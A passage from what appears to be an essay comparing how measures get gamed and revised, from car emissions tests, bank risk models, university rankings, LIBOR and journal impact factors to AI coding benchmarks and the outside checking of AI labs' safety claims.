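Verified lasted 18 months as OpenAI's preferred public coding test, while Pro lasted about five. The company now hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks specifically for testing models. These tasks should avoid many of the faulty tests, and keeping them private would reduce contamination. But writing tasks costs much more than collecting them from existing projects.

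### From NEDC to WLTP

European regulators long measured the fuel consumption of new cars with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which lasted about 20 minutes at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. The same test gave each car's official carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, which depend directly on how much fuel it burns. In 2009, the European Union adopted binding limits on the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars, and several countries also base car taxes on the official figures.

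Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit, have for years tracked the gap between these figures and real driving, measured as the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official value. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) gives a gap of 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. Its long-run figures come from Spritmonitor, a website where German drivers record their fuel use. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2018), which drew on 15 data sources in eight countries, put the gap at 39 per cent in 2017, when it stopped growing for the first time in years.

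A carmaker could widen the gap between official and real emissions without breaking any rule. Under the NEDC, for example, it could start the test with a fully charged battery, which spared the engine some work. Stop-start systems, which switch off the engine when the car stands still, also saved a lot of fuel in the test because the car was stationary for almost a quarter of it. They save fuel on the road too, but less for someone who drives mostly on motorways. Official emissions fell by 26 per cent between 2009 and 2020, while real emissions fell by only 12 per cent.

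From September 2017 the EU gradually replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a longer and faster test with tighter rules. Two years earlier, the ICCT had predicted that the new test would cut the gap by about half but might contain loopholes that would let it grow again. The test did better than that at first. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30 per cent by the old test and 8 per cent by the new one. (An earlier ICCT calculation gave 33 per cent for the old test.)

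### The road tests that exposed Volkswagen

A better laboratory test is little use if a car's software can detect it. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, drove three diesel cars on American roads and measured their exhaust with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. California's regulators investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained software that detected the official test and fully activated the pollution controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

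Volkswagen's fraud concerned nitrogen oxides, so it doesn't explain the gap in fuel consumption, which grew largely through legal means. A carmaker willing to cheat could have reprogrammed its cars to recognise a longer laboratory test, so European regulators added a road test for nitrogen oxides and some other pollutants. They still measure official CO2 emissions in the laboratory, but national authorities must now also test cars already in use to verify these figures, according to a European Commission report. In 2015, the ICCT had called for more checks of production cars.

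### Did the gap reopen?

The gap has widened again slightly for cars without a plug. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024), an earlier edition of the study by Díaz and colleagues, used records from about 162,600 cars on Spritmonitor and found that the gap grew from about 8 per cent in 2018 to 14 per cent in 2022. E-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports that the carmakers' association, ACEA, objected that official monitoring of cars on the road had begun only in 2021, too recently to establish a trend. The objection had some merit, since Díaz and colleagues, using newer data, put the Spritmonitor gap at only 11 to 12 per cent for cars registered from 2021 to 2023, and it seems to have stabilised in 2024.

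On these figures, changing the test narrowed the gap by 22 percentage points, but the gap widened again by about 4 points over the next five years. That is about 0.8 points a year, compared with about 2.2 a year between 2001 and 2016. At the newer rate, the gap would take more than 20 years to return to its 2018 level under the NEDC.

Some of this growth may come from the way the EU introduced the test. It planned to set carmakers' 2025 targets as a percentage cut from their 2021 WLTP emissions, so a carmaker with higher official emissions in 2021 would get an easier target. In 2018 the European Commission reported signs that some carmakers were declaring higher values than they had measured, and legislators changed the rules to prevent this. If overstated values made the gap look too small at first, part of its later growth came from the end of that overstatement.

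Official monitoring also shows a small increase. Since 2021, the EU has required new cars to record their own fuel use, and the European Environment Agency's latest data cover 9.9 million cars and vans. InsideEVs' *Europe may ditch WLTP* reports a gap of 23.7 per cent for petrol and 18.1 per cent for diesel in the first results, from about 617,000 cars. According to Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy*, the Commission cautioned that these data were not yet broad or representative enough for firm conclusions.

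Díaz and colleagues had records for about 7.8 million cars. Leaving out plug-in hybrids, they found a gap of 18 per cent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 per cent for those registered in 2023. These figures are higher than Spritmonitor's, probably because they include more company cars, which tend to have larger gaps. The 2023 data came from only 13 per cent of the cars registered that year, and the gap would have been about 23 per cent without an adjustment to match the whole market.

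*Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) also shows, using Dutch fuel-card records, that the gap for petrol and diesel cars grows again from 2022 onwards. Three sources covering different kinds of drivers now show the gap reopening, but it is still far smaller than under the old test.

### Plug-in hybrids

The new test works much worse for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel.

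| Year of registration | Gap, cars without a plug | Gap, plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

A laboratory can measure what a plug-in hybrid emits in each mode, but not how often its owner will charge it. The official emissions figure therefore depends on the utility factor, the assumed share of distance that the car will cover mainly on battery power. The assumed share is higher for cars with a longer electric range.

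The percentage gap between plug-in hybrids' official and real emissions can grow while their real emissions fall, so a growing gap doesn't prove that the cars are getting worse. Suppose a car emits nothing on battery power and 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre on fuel. If regulators assume it runs on electricity for 80 per cent of the distance, its official emissions are 30 grams. If the real share is 30 per cent, it emits 105 grams, which is 250 per cent more. If a bigger battery then raises the assumed share to 90 per cent and the real share to 35 per cent, official emissions halve to 15 grams and real emissions fall slightly to 97.5 grams, but the gap grows to 550 per cent.

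In this case, though, plug-in hybrids did get slightly worse. The campaign group Transport & Environment compared official data on cars from 2023 and 2024 in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. The plug-in hybrids' average emissions on the road rose from 138 to 145 grams per kilometre, while their official emissions fell from 28 to 24. Conventional cars emitted 169 grams on the road, so plug-in hybrids emitted only 14 per cent less.

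A carmaker can benefit from this without cheating. It gets credit towards its emissions target for selling a car with a long electric range, even if the owner never plugs it in, and gets no extra credit for persuading the owner to do so.

These errors affect the whole market. Official average emissions of new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15 per cent. If zero-emission cars are excluded, the official fall was 16 per cent and the real fall was 1 per cent.

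### Lobbying over a correction

The EU planned to correct the utility factor in two steps, around 2025 and around 2027. According to the Dutch government's report, the revised method was expected to narrow the gap for plug-in hybrids. In June 2026, the Commission scheduled the next update for November 29.

In March, the presidents of the European carmakers' and suppliers' associations, Ola Källenius and Matthias Zink, had already asked the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to stop tightening the utility factor. In their letter, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), they argued that further tightening would push most plug-in hybrids above the 50-gram limit for low-emission vehicles, costing them incentives and endangering jobs and investment. They also pointed out that the real share of electric driving varied from about 15 per cent in Romania to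 almost 50 per cent in Scandinavia, which they attributed to the price and availability of charging.

It is reasonable to say that carmakers can't control charging prices, but that is an argument for a more lenient target or more public chargers, and it doesn't make the official figure accurate. The shares quoted in the letter suggest that an assumption well above 50 per cent would be wrong almost everywhere in Europe. Källenius also runs Mercedes-Benz, whose plug-in hybrids had the largest gap of the major makes Díaz and colleagues compared, at 614 per cent for cars registered in 2023.

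The day before the update was due, the Commission proposed postponing it until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. It said this would encourage longer ranges and give carmakers time to invest, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Member states and the European Parliament can still object. New plug-in hybrids had an average range of 78.4 kilometres in 2024, about 10 more than the year before, according to the carmakers' letter. If ranges have kept growing, the exemption could cover much of the market.

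The official share of electric driving already rises with range, so carmakers receive credit in advance for the extra electric driving that a longer range may well encourage. The postponement lets them keep that credit even if owners don't change their habits.

### From fixed weights to banks' own models

Bank regulators have revised their main measure of risk twice, and the first revision let banks calculate it themselves. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. Regulators want banks with riskier loans to hold more capital, but they can't observe the risk directly.

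In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, agreed on fixed risk weights for bank loans. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage usually counted at half its value, and a loan to the government of a rich country counted as nothing. Banks had to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of the total, so €100 million of company loans required €8 million of capital, whether the companies were very safe or close to bankruptcy. A bank could therefore make riskier loans to weaker companies, and charge them more interest, without holding more capital.

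The second Basel accord, in 2004, tried to correct this by letting banks use their own models to estimate risk if their supervisor approved. A formula turns the estimated chance that a borrower will default within a year into a risk weight. With standard assumptions about the loan's length and the loss after a default, a 1 per cent chance gives a weight of about 92 per cent for a large company, and a 0.5 per cent chance gives about 70 per cent. A bank that reported the lower chance on €100 million of loans would need €5.6 million of capital instead of €7.4 million, so it gained by underestimating the risk.

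German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could compare loans already under the new rules with loans from the same bank that had not yet moved. Banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans under the new rules, but more of those loans defaulted. An earlier version of the paper found that defaults exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Underreporting was greater at banks that had more to gain from it.

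The new system came into force shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, and even models built in good faith on data from calm years could have predicted too few defaults. But the crisis should have affected both groups of loans, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them or the higher interest rates. The study covers only Germany, and supervisors elsewhere may have been stricter. It is still stronger evidence of gaming than most AI cases offer, because the researchers could compare the reported risk with what later happened to each loan.

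In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirement. A bank's total risk-weighted lending can't be less than 72.5 per cent of what the regulators' standard weights would give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion.

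The floor limits underreporting but doesn't prevent it. A bank whose accurate total is €85 billion can still report €73 billion. The floor can also penalise a bank whose loans are safe enough to justify €60 billion. Such a bank could replace some of them with riskier, more profitable loans without needing more capital, which was the problem with the original weights. The revision was also slow. The EU began applying the floor only in 2025 and is phasing it in over several years.

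### How long the benefit lasts

How long a revision helps depends partly on how quickly people adapt to it. A carmaker may need years to redesign an engine for a new test, but AI companies release new models every few months, and anyone can study a public benchmark as soon as it comes out. Revising a test every five years might be enough for cars but would very likely be too slow for AI.

The benefit of a revision also depends on what it leaves unchanged. WLTP held up well for ordinary cars because it removed many of the allowances that carmakers had used, but it still relied on an optimistic assumption about how people drive plug-in hybrids. SWE-bench Pro used new tasks but drew them from the same kind of source. The second Basel accord replaced crude weights with more precise estimates, but the banks that supplied those estimates would profit from low ones.

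Running the old and new measures side by side for a while, as the EU did with cars in 2018 and OpenAI did with GPT-4o, shows how much of a change in the score comes from the new measure. It doesn't give a permanent rate for converting old scores to new ones. GPT-4o's score roughly doubled when OpenAI removed the faulty tasks, but a model that scored 60 per cent on the original test couldn't double its score, because the maximum is 100 per cent.

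Regulators could also make some revisions automatic. EU law requires the Commission to assess a mechanism that would use data from cars on the road to adjust each carmaker's official performance from 2030. Díaz and colleagues want it to start as early as 2027. Carmakers would then gain less from a growing gap, and the Commission would not have to negotiate every correction. But carmakers could still lobby over the formula and its starting date. One day before the plug-in hybrid update was due, the Commission proposed postponing it.

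## What happens when a metric is publicly challenged?

When the people who run a metric don't want to revise it, outsiders can publish evidence against it or refuse to supply the data it needs. Critics have used these tactics against a World Bank index of business regulation, the best-known American university ranking, a benchmark interest rate and a measure of scientific journals. One challenge led to a new formula within two months, while another has changed fairly little in thirteen years.

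### Chile's rank

The World Bank, an international lender owned by its member governments, published the Doing Business report from 2003 to 2019. It ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to do things like start a company, pay taxes and register property. Governments designed reforms to improve their rank, and Rwanda had a ministry for this purpose.

In January 2018 the World Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that changes of method had distorted Chile's rank, and he apologised to the country. The Oakland Institute's *How World Bank Unfairly Influenced Its Own Competitiveness Rankings*, a copy of that article, shows Chile ranking between 25th and 57th since 2006. Its rank fell during both terms of a socialist president, Michelle Bachelet, and rose in between under a conservative, Sebastián Piñera. Romer hinted at a political motive, then wrote a few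 days later that he had seen no sign of manipulation. The Bank's president accepted his resignation before the end of the month.

In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Sandefur and Wadhwa, two researchers at a Washington think tank, tested the complaint by recalculating the rankings for 2006 to 2018 with the same indicators and countries throughout. Chile's swings became far smaller. For most other countries, the official and recalculated ranks were much closer than they were for Chile. The researchers doubted there had been a plot, and they published their data and code so that anyone could repeat the exercise.

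The index's former head, Augusto Lopez-Claros, replied that Chile had also slipped because its neighbours were doing more. Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018) quotes his count of reforms over four editions, which was two for Chile, six for Colombia and eight for Mexico. That may explain why Mexico overtook Chile, but not the gap between the official ranking and the recalculated one, because the neighbours' reforms count in both.

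Shanta Devarajan, a senior director in the Bank's research department, defended the changes in method on a World Bank blog. He wrote that an outside review in 2013 had recommended broader indicators and that the Bank had consulted widely before adopting them. The review had also recommended that the Bank stop publishing an overall ranking, but the Bank ignored that recommendation.

That February, the Center for Global Development published Sandefur's answer, which was about India. The Bank had announced that India had risen from 130th to 100th, but it had already revised the previous year's data, and on the revised figures India would have started from 123rd. Seven of the 30 places therefore came from using the unrevised starting rank, and most of the rest depended on recent changes of method.

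The World Bank's *Doing Business External Audit 2018* (2018), which the Bank commissioned later in 2018, suggested a compromise in which the Bank would publish a separate set of stable indicators, such as the costs and delays of complying with rules, that readers could compare across all years. The Bank then published two more editions with an overall ranking.

### China's seven places

Recalculating the index couldn't have revealed its worst fault. In October 2017, three months before Romer's interview, the draft of the next report put China 85th, down from 78th. The Bank was asking its member governments for more capital at the time, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about the country's rank.

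Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers hired by the Bank, describe what followed in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, drawing on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked how China would rank if its figures included Hong Kong's. It would have ranked 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff also considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of an average, but that would have raised other countries too. In the end, a few managers looked for items in China's data that could plausibly be scored differently without affecting any other country. They changed three, which raised China's score by almost a point and returned it to 78th.

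The investigators found no proof that Kim ordered the changes. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* records that Georgieva, who now heads the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The investigators also described improper changes two years later that lifted Saudi Arabia above Jordan on a list of the most improved countries and removed Azerbaijan from it.

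According to Romer's *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Devarajan was the director who told Georgieva he could "live with" the new Chinese figures. He had first advised her to publish the real ones. Four months later, he publicly defended the index against critics who knew nothing about this. Sandefur and Wadhwa had built their fixed-method ranking from the Bank's own indicators, so any false entry in those indicators also went into their ranking.

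Employees reported the irregularities internally in June 2020. The Bank paused the report that August and closed it on September 16, 2021, the day after the date on the lawyers' report. The lawyers had recommended repairs, including written procedures, outside audits and open data. The World Bank (2021) said it decided to discontinue the report after weighing all the reviews and audits.

The Bretton Woods Project's *Global civil society achieves significant victory* (2021) credits campaigners and academics who had criticised the index for years. They deserve some credit, since a respected index might have survived the scandal. But the Bank had disregarded expert advice in 2013 and a public recalculation in 2018, and acted only after an internal warning led to proof that staff had altered data.

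### A successor without a rank

The Bank's new index, Business Ready (B-READY), came out in October 2024 with 50 economies, and a second edition in December 2025 covered 101. B-READY corrects several faults that critics had named in Doing Business. The old index treated taxes, minimum wages and safety rules purely as costs, while the new one also gives points for benefits to workers, consumers and the environment. The Bank now surveys firms about what happens in practice as well as asking lawyers what the law requires. It also publishes all the detailed data and tools for reproducing the results, so the kind of check that Sandefur and Wadhwa had to assemble themselves is now routine.

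The new index also gives no overall score. Each country gets separate scores for its regulations, its public services and how efficiently the two work in practice, and the report sorts countries into fifths on each. People still report overall results. A Philippine official announced that his country had "placed 53rd out of 101 economies", according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). The North Africa Post's *Morocco Ranks Second in Africa on World Bank Business Climate Assessment* gives Morocco an aggregate score of 63.44. Anyone can average the three published scores, but at least the Bank no longer publishes an overall score itself, so governments have no official overall rank to lobby it about.

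### How law schools rearranged themselves

*U.S. News & World Report* ranks American universities and professional schools. *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, draws on more than 200 interviews to examine how the *U.S. News* law-school ranking affected the schools. Few deans thought the ranking measured quality well, but they felt they had to compete because applicants, alumni and employers all looked at it.

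Much of what the schools did was legal and changed the schools themselves. They moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high admission test scores, because the median score counted towards the rank. They spent heavily on brochures for the academics elsewhere who filled in the reputation survey. Some gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates around the date used to measure employment for the ranking.

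Some schools also moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students the median originally excluded. If a school with 200 students reclassifies the 40 with the lowest scores, its median rises from about the 100th-highest score to about the 80th, although the school has the same students. U.S. News began counting part-time students in 2009. Espeland and Sauder's work made the damage well known among scholars, but U.S. News kept publishing the ranking, with occasional fixes like this one.

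### One professor and a class directory

The challenge to Columbia University's rank was much narrower. Columbia had climbed from 18th in 1988 to second in September 2021, tied with Harvard and MIT. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked the figures behind that climb using only public sources.

| Measure | Columbia's figure in the ranking | Thaddeus's figure |
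|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% |
| Faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | at most 96% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per member of faculty | 6 | 8–11 |

Thaddeus took the class sizes from Columbia's online directory, which lists the enrolment of every course. He couldn't tell which of 939 advanced classes had any undergraduates in them, so he did the calculation twice, once with all of them and once with none. The true figure had to lie between the two results, and Columbia's was far outside that range. He checked the figure for full-time faculty by comparing two of Columbia's own reports. Columbia had told U.S. News that it had 173 part-time teachers outside medicine, but had told the federal government that it had 1,662.

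Those four measures made up only 13 per cent of the ranking. Spending per student made up another 10 per cent. Columbia claimed to spend $3.1 billion a year on teaching, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton together. Thaddeus concluded that much of this was the cost of treating patients at its medical centre.

Graduation rates mattered even more, and here Columbia's data were accurate. But the ranking left out transfer students, who made up over 30 per cent of Columbia's new undergraduates. Among students who entered in 2012–13, 85 per cent of transfers graduated within six years, compared with 96 per cent of the rest. Including transfers would have moved Columbia from 6th to 26th on graduation rates. Auditing the data for honesty would not have caught this, because the problem was in the ranking's formula.

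Columbia at first defended its rank, as the title of Byrne's *Columbia Claims It Deserves Its No. 2 Rank* (2022) suggests. By the end of June it had begun a review and decided not to submit data that year. In September it acknowledged submitting inaccurate figures, and U.S. News placed it 18th. Columbia also began releasing the Common Data Set, a standard form that every other Ivy League university already published, and later stopped participating in the ranking. In 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by former students. About 22,000 people were eligible, and each would get about $273 if they all applied, according to the *New York Times*, as quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025).

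Thaddeus quickly got Columbia's ranking corrected, which would usually count as a complete success. He didn't see it that way, because he wanted people to ignore the ranking altogether. Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value of Ivy League* (2022) quotes him calling it "ridiculous" to conclude that Columbia was now the 18th best university in the country.

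### The boycott

Yale Law School, which had always ranked first in U.S. News, announced in November 2022 that it would stop supplying data for the ranking. Harvard followed the same day, and more than 40 law schools eventually joined. They complained that the ranking discouraged them from helping poorer students, and that it treated graduates on school-funded public-interest fellowships as less than fully employed.

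U.S. News conceded several points within seven weeks. Its next law-school ranking, in May 2023, counted those fellowships in full, cut the weight of reputation surveys from 40 to 25 per cent and raised the weight of employment after graduation from 14 to 33 per cent. It also used figures that the American Bar Association already published, so U.S. News could rank even schools that didn't cooperate. Yale came first again, this time tied with Stanford.

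The schools got a better formula but lost their leverage, because a ranking built on public data doesn't need their cooperation. In September 2023 U.S. News also revised its main university ranking, in which Columbia placed 12th without submitting data. The revision dropped class size and faculty degrees, two of the measures that Thaddeus had found Columbia misreporting, though it's unclear how much his audit influenced the change.

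### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was meant to reflect the interest rate that large banks paid to borrow from one another. Every working day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow. When the panel had 16 banks, the administrator threw out the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight. The Wheatley Review (2012), a British government inquiry, estimated that at least $300 trillion of loans and other contracts depended on the result.

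Discarding extreme answers doesn't fully protect the average, because a bank can move it even when its own answer is discarded. Suppose the 16 answers are spaced one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) apart, and the bank with the highest answer switches to the lowest. The administrator discards that bank's answer both times, but every other answer moves up one place in the order. A different eight answers now fall in the middle, and their average is one basis point lower. On three-month contracts worth $10 billion, that changes the interest by $250,000.

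Doubts about LIBOR became public in April 2008, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that bankers suspected one another of understating their borrowing costs to avoid looking weak in the financial crisis. The dollar rate rose sharply over the next two days, presumably because some banks feared exposure. In May the newspaper compared the banks' reported costs with the price of insuring their debts and found some of the reported costs suspiciously low. The British Bankers' Association, which ran LIBOR, defended it, and that October the International Monetary Fund still judged the dollar rate accurate for a typical creditworthy bank.

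Academics could not settle the matter either. Snider and Youle (2010) found that banks' answers bunched near the cut-off for the middle eight, as they would if banks were trying to move the average. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues, in *Libor manipulation?* (2012), found odd patterns in individual answers but thought the evidence didn't fit an effective manipulation of the one-month dollar rate. Both teams had to argue indirectly because banks were making so few loans to each other on these terms that there was hardly any true rate to compare the answers with.

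In June 2012 Barclays paid about $450 million to British and American authorities over its submissions to Libor, a benchmark interest rate calculated from banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. Emails and phone records showed traders asking colleagues for estimates that suited their bets, and managers asking for low estimates during the financial crisis. Other banks were later fined too, and the total eventually reached roughly $9 billion. But in July 2025 the British Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known trader to go to prison, because the judge had misdirected the jury.

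The Wheatley Review recommended revising LIBOR through legal regulation, a new administrator and more use of real transactions, but these changes couldn't create transactions where none existed. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's financial regulator, said in 2017 that about a dozen banks submitted a rate every day for one version of LIBOR, yet had made just 15 relevant loans between them in all of 2016. He announced that his agency would stop pressing banks to take part after 2021. Most versions ended in December 2021, and the dollar panel ended in June 2023.

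The American replacement for LIBOR, SOFR, is calculated from actual overnight loans backed by government bonds, often more than a trillion dollars' worth a day, which makes it very hard to fake. Because these loans are so well secured, their interest rates reflect almost none of the risk that a bank will fail. Regulators got a trustworthy rate partly by no longer measuring that risk, which LIBOR was meant to include.

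### The impact factor

A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its recent papers receive. Clarivate, which now owns the metric, counts the citations in one year to anything the journal published in the previous two, then divides by the number of research articles and reviews it published in those two years. Librarians used the impact factor to choose subscriptions. Hiring and promotion committees then began to judge scientists by the journals they published in.

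A journal's impact factor is an average, so it is a poor guide to any one paper. If ten of a journal's 100 papers get 40 citations each and the other 90 get two each, its impact factor is 5.8, well above the count for 90 per cent of its papers. Larivière and colleagues (2016) found that in a group of well-known journals, about 65 to 75 per cent of papers had fewer citations than the impact factor. The figure is also hard to check. In 2007 the editors of the *Journal of Cell Biology* reported that they had bought the underlying data and still couldn't reproduce the published numbers.

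In May 2013 a group of editors, publishers and scientists issued the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). It asks institutions not to use journal-based metrics to judge individual papers or people. More than 20,000 individuals and organisations have signed it.

It is much less clear whether signing changed hiring. McKiernan and colleagues (2019) searched 864 documents on promotion and tenure from 129 American and Canadian universities. They found that 23 per cent of the universities mentioned the impact factor or something close to it, and 87 per cent of those supported its use in at least one document. Rice and colleagues (2020) found it in the criteria of 28 per cent of 92 biomedical faculties around the world. These snapshots show that the practice continued after the declaration, but not whether signatories reduced it more than others. Written criteria also don't show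 what committee members say to each other. A proper test would compare the people appointed before and after a university signed, and do the same at similar universities that didn't sign.

Some signatories have made real changes. Utrecht University, for example, announced in 2021 that it would drop the impact factor from all its hiring and promotion decisions. But an institution can also sign without changing its practice. Since 2021, Wellcome, a large British research charity, has required the institutions it funds to commit publicly to principles like DORA's, which gives a university a reason to sign even if its committees don't follow them.

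### Comparing the challenges

| Challenge | Access to underlying data | Available substitute | Who had power to drop or change the metric | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Business, January 2018 | Indicators public, tampering visible only to staff | None ready | World Bank management | 3 years 8 months to closure |
| Columbia's rank, February 2022 | Class lists and federal reports public | Common Data Set, government websites | Columbia for its data, U.S. News for the rank | 7 months |
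| Law-school boycott, November 2022 | Schools held their own, bar association published much of it | A formula using the public figures | U.S. News | Under 2 months to new rules |
| LIBOR, April 2008 | Banks' answers public, few real loans to compare | Transaction-based rates, from 2018 | Regulators, banks and everyone with a contract | Nearly 14 years, 15 for the dollar |
| Impact factor, May 2013 | Mostly behind a subscription | Reading the papers, citation counts for each paper | Thousands of universities and committees | Still in use after 13 years |

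The clearest pattern is that the outcome depended on who had the power to change the metric. One publisher could rewrite the law-school ranking formula in weeks. LIBOR was written into contracts that ran for decades between parties who would gain or lose from any replacement, and the United States Congress had to pass a law in 2022 to replace it in contracts that specified no workable alternative. A department that ignores the impact factor on its own may hurt its junior scientists, who will soon be applying for jobs at departments that still use it.

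Owners didn't always change a metric just because they could, though. The World Bank could have dropped its ranking at any time after 2013. Owners seem to have acted when keeping the metric had become more embarrassing or expensive than changing it, but this explanation is made in hindsight and is hard to test.

Open data made a challenge convincing but didn't ensure that anyone acted on it. Thaddeus and Sandefur both published checks that others could repeat. Thaddeus showed that specific numbers were false, which Columbia could hardly defend, and he got a result in seven months. Sandefur showed that a method was unstable, but the World Bank could call the changes improvements, and it brushed his challenge aside. Having a substitute for the challenged metric mattered most when a decision couldn't wait. Countries managed for three years without an index of business regulation, but a lender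 can't calculate this month's mortgage payments without an interest rate.

Five cases can't establish much, and these five are a biased sample. People write about challenges that grew into scandals, not about faults that an owner corrected after one polite email or critics whom everybody ignored. The 2013 advice to drop the Doing Business ranking came close to being one of the ignored criticisms, and would be obscure today if the index had survived. To find out which conditions matter, somebody would have to list all the published criticisms of a set of metrics, including the forgotten ones, and trace what happened after each.

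### What challenges cost

People who challenge a metric can put their careers at risk. Nearly all the Doing Business employees whom Machen and colleagues interviewed described a climate of fear under Simeon Djankov, who ran the unit in 2019. Several believed they had lost promotions or responsibilities for resisting him. Employees on short contracts had the most to fear, since some would have had to leave the United States if the Bank hadn't renewed them. The team raised its concerns with management only after Djankov had left. He denied having revised the Chinese data. Thaddeus, by contrast, was a full professor and worked from public records, so he didn't need permission or quite the same kind of courage.

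A challenge to a metric can also discredit data that it hasn't shown to be wrong. When the Bank closed Doing Business, it stopped collecting simple facts such as the number of days needed to register a company, which the 2018 audit had considered stable enough to compare across years. In the Netherlands, about 170 academics signed an open letter in 2021 against the research assessment reform that included Utrecht's decision. They feared that committees would judge more arbitrarily without numbers. Their concern was reasonable, because a young scientist with no famous supervisor may do better under a crude metric than under the private opinions of senior colleagues.

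Some challengers simply dislike their score. China and Chile both had cause to complain that Doing Business missed what was happening in their economies, but such complaints are weak evidence for or against the metric. Chile's case became persuasive when two outsiders recalculated its rank using a method that treated every country alike. China's officials never published anything comparable. Highly ranked challengers may also have interests of their own. Yale had no low rank to resent, but it had little to lose by leaving a ranking it didn't need.

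### The AI challenges

| Challenge | Access to underlying data | Available substitute | Who had power to drop or change the metric | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Leaderboard Illusion* on Chatbot Arena, April 2025 | Partial, and helped by one competitor's own records | Other tests, few with so many human votes | Arena | Under 2 months for some changes, others refused |
| METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey, 2026 | Summaries and confidential material | METR's own tests, estimates of the pace of research | Anthropic | New threshold the same year, link to the review unclear |
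| OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | Nearly complete | SWE-bench Pro, for five months | Each developer that reports a score | Immediate at OpenAI |

All three moved faster than LIBOR or the impact factor, because no thirty-year contract refers to a coding benchmark and a company can stop quoting one overnight. But the challengers were mostly insiders of some kind. Many of Arena's critics worked for a competitor, OpenAI had helped create the test it audited, and Anthropic could have blocked METR's review.

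Safety thresholds would be the hardest metric for outsiders to challenge. Researchers needed only a car and some portable equipment to catch Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests. An outsider who doubts a laboratory's claim about an unreleased model can't buy the model to test it. The laboratory's staff could check the claim, but they are in much the same position as the World Bank employees who worked on Doing Business.

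## Can independent auditors, outcome checks and several measures limit the drift?

Outsiders rely on someone with access to test an unreleased AI model, and the developer usually chooses that person. Companies also pick and pay the accountants who check their books, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to pick and pay the people who measured their pollution. Gujarat's regulator let economists run an experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of the participating factories, which provides unusually good evidence on whether independence matters.

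### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the regulator. Under the original rules an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

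*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of 233 plants and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks earned more. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

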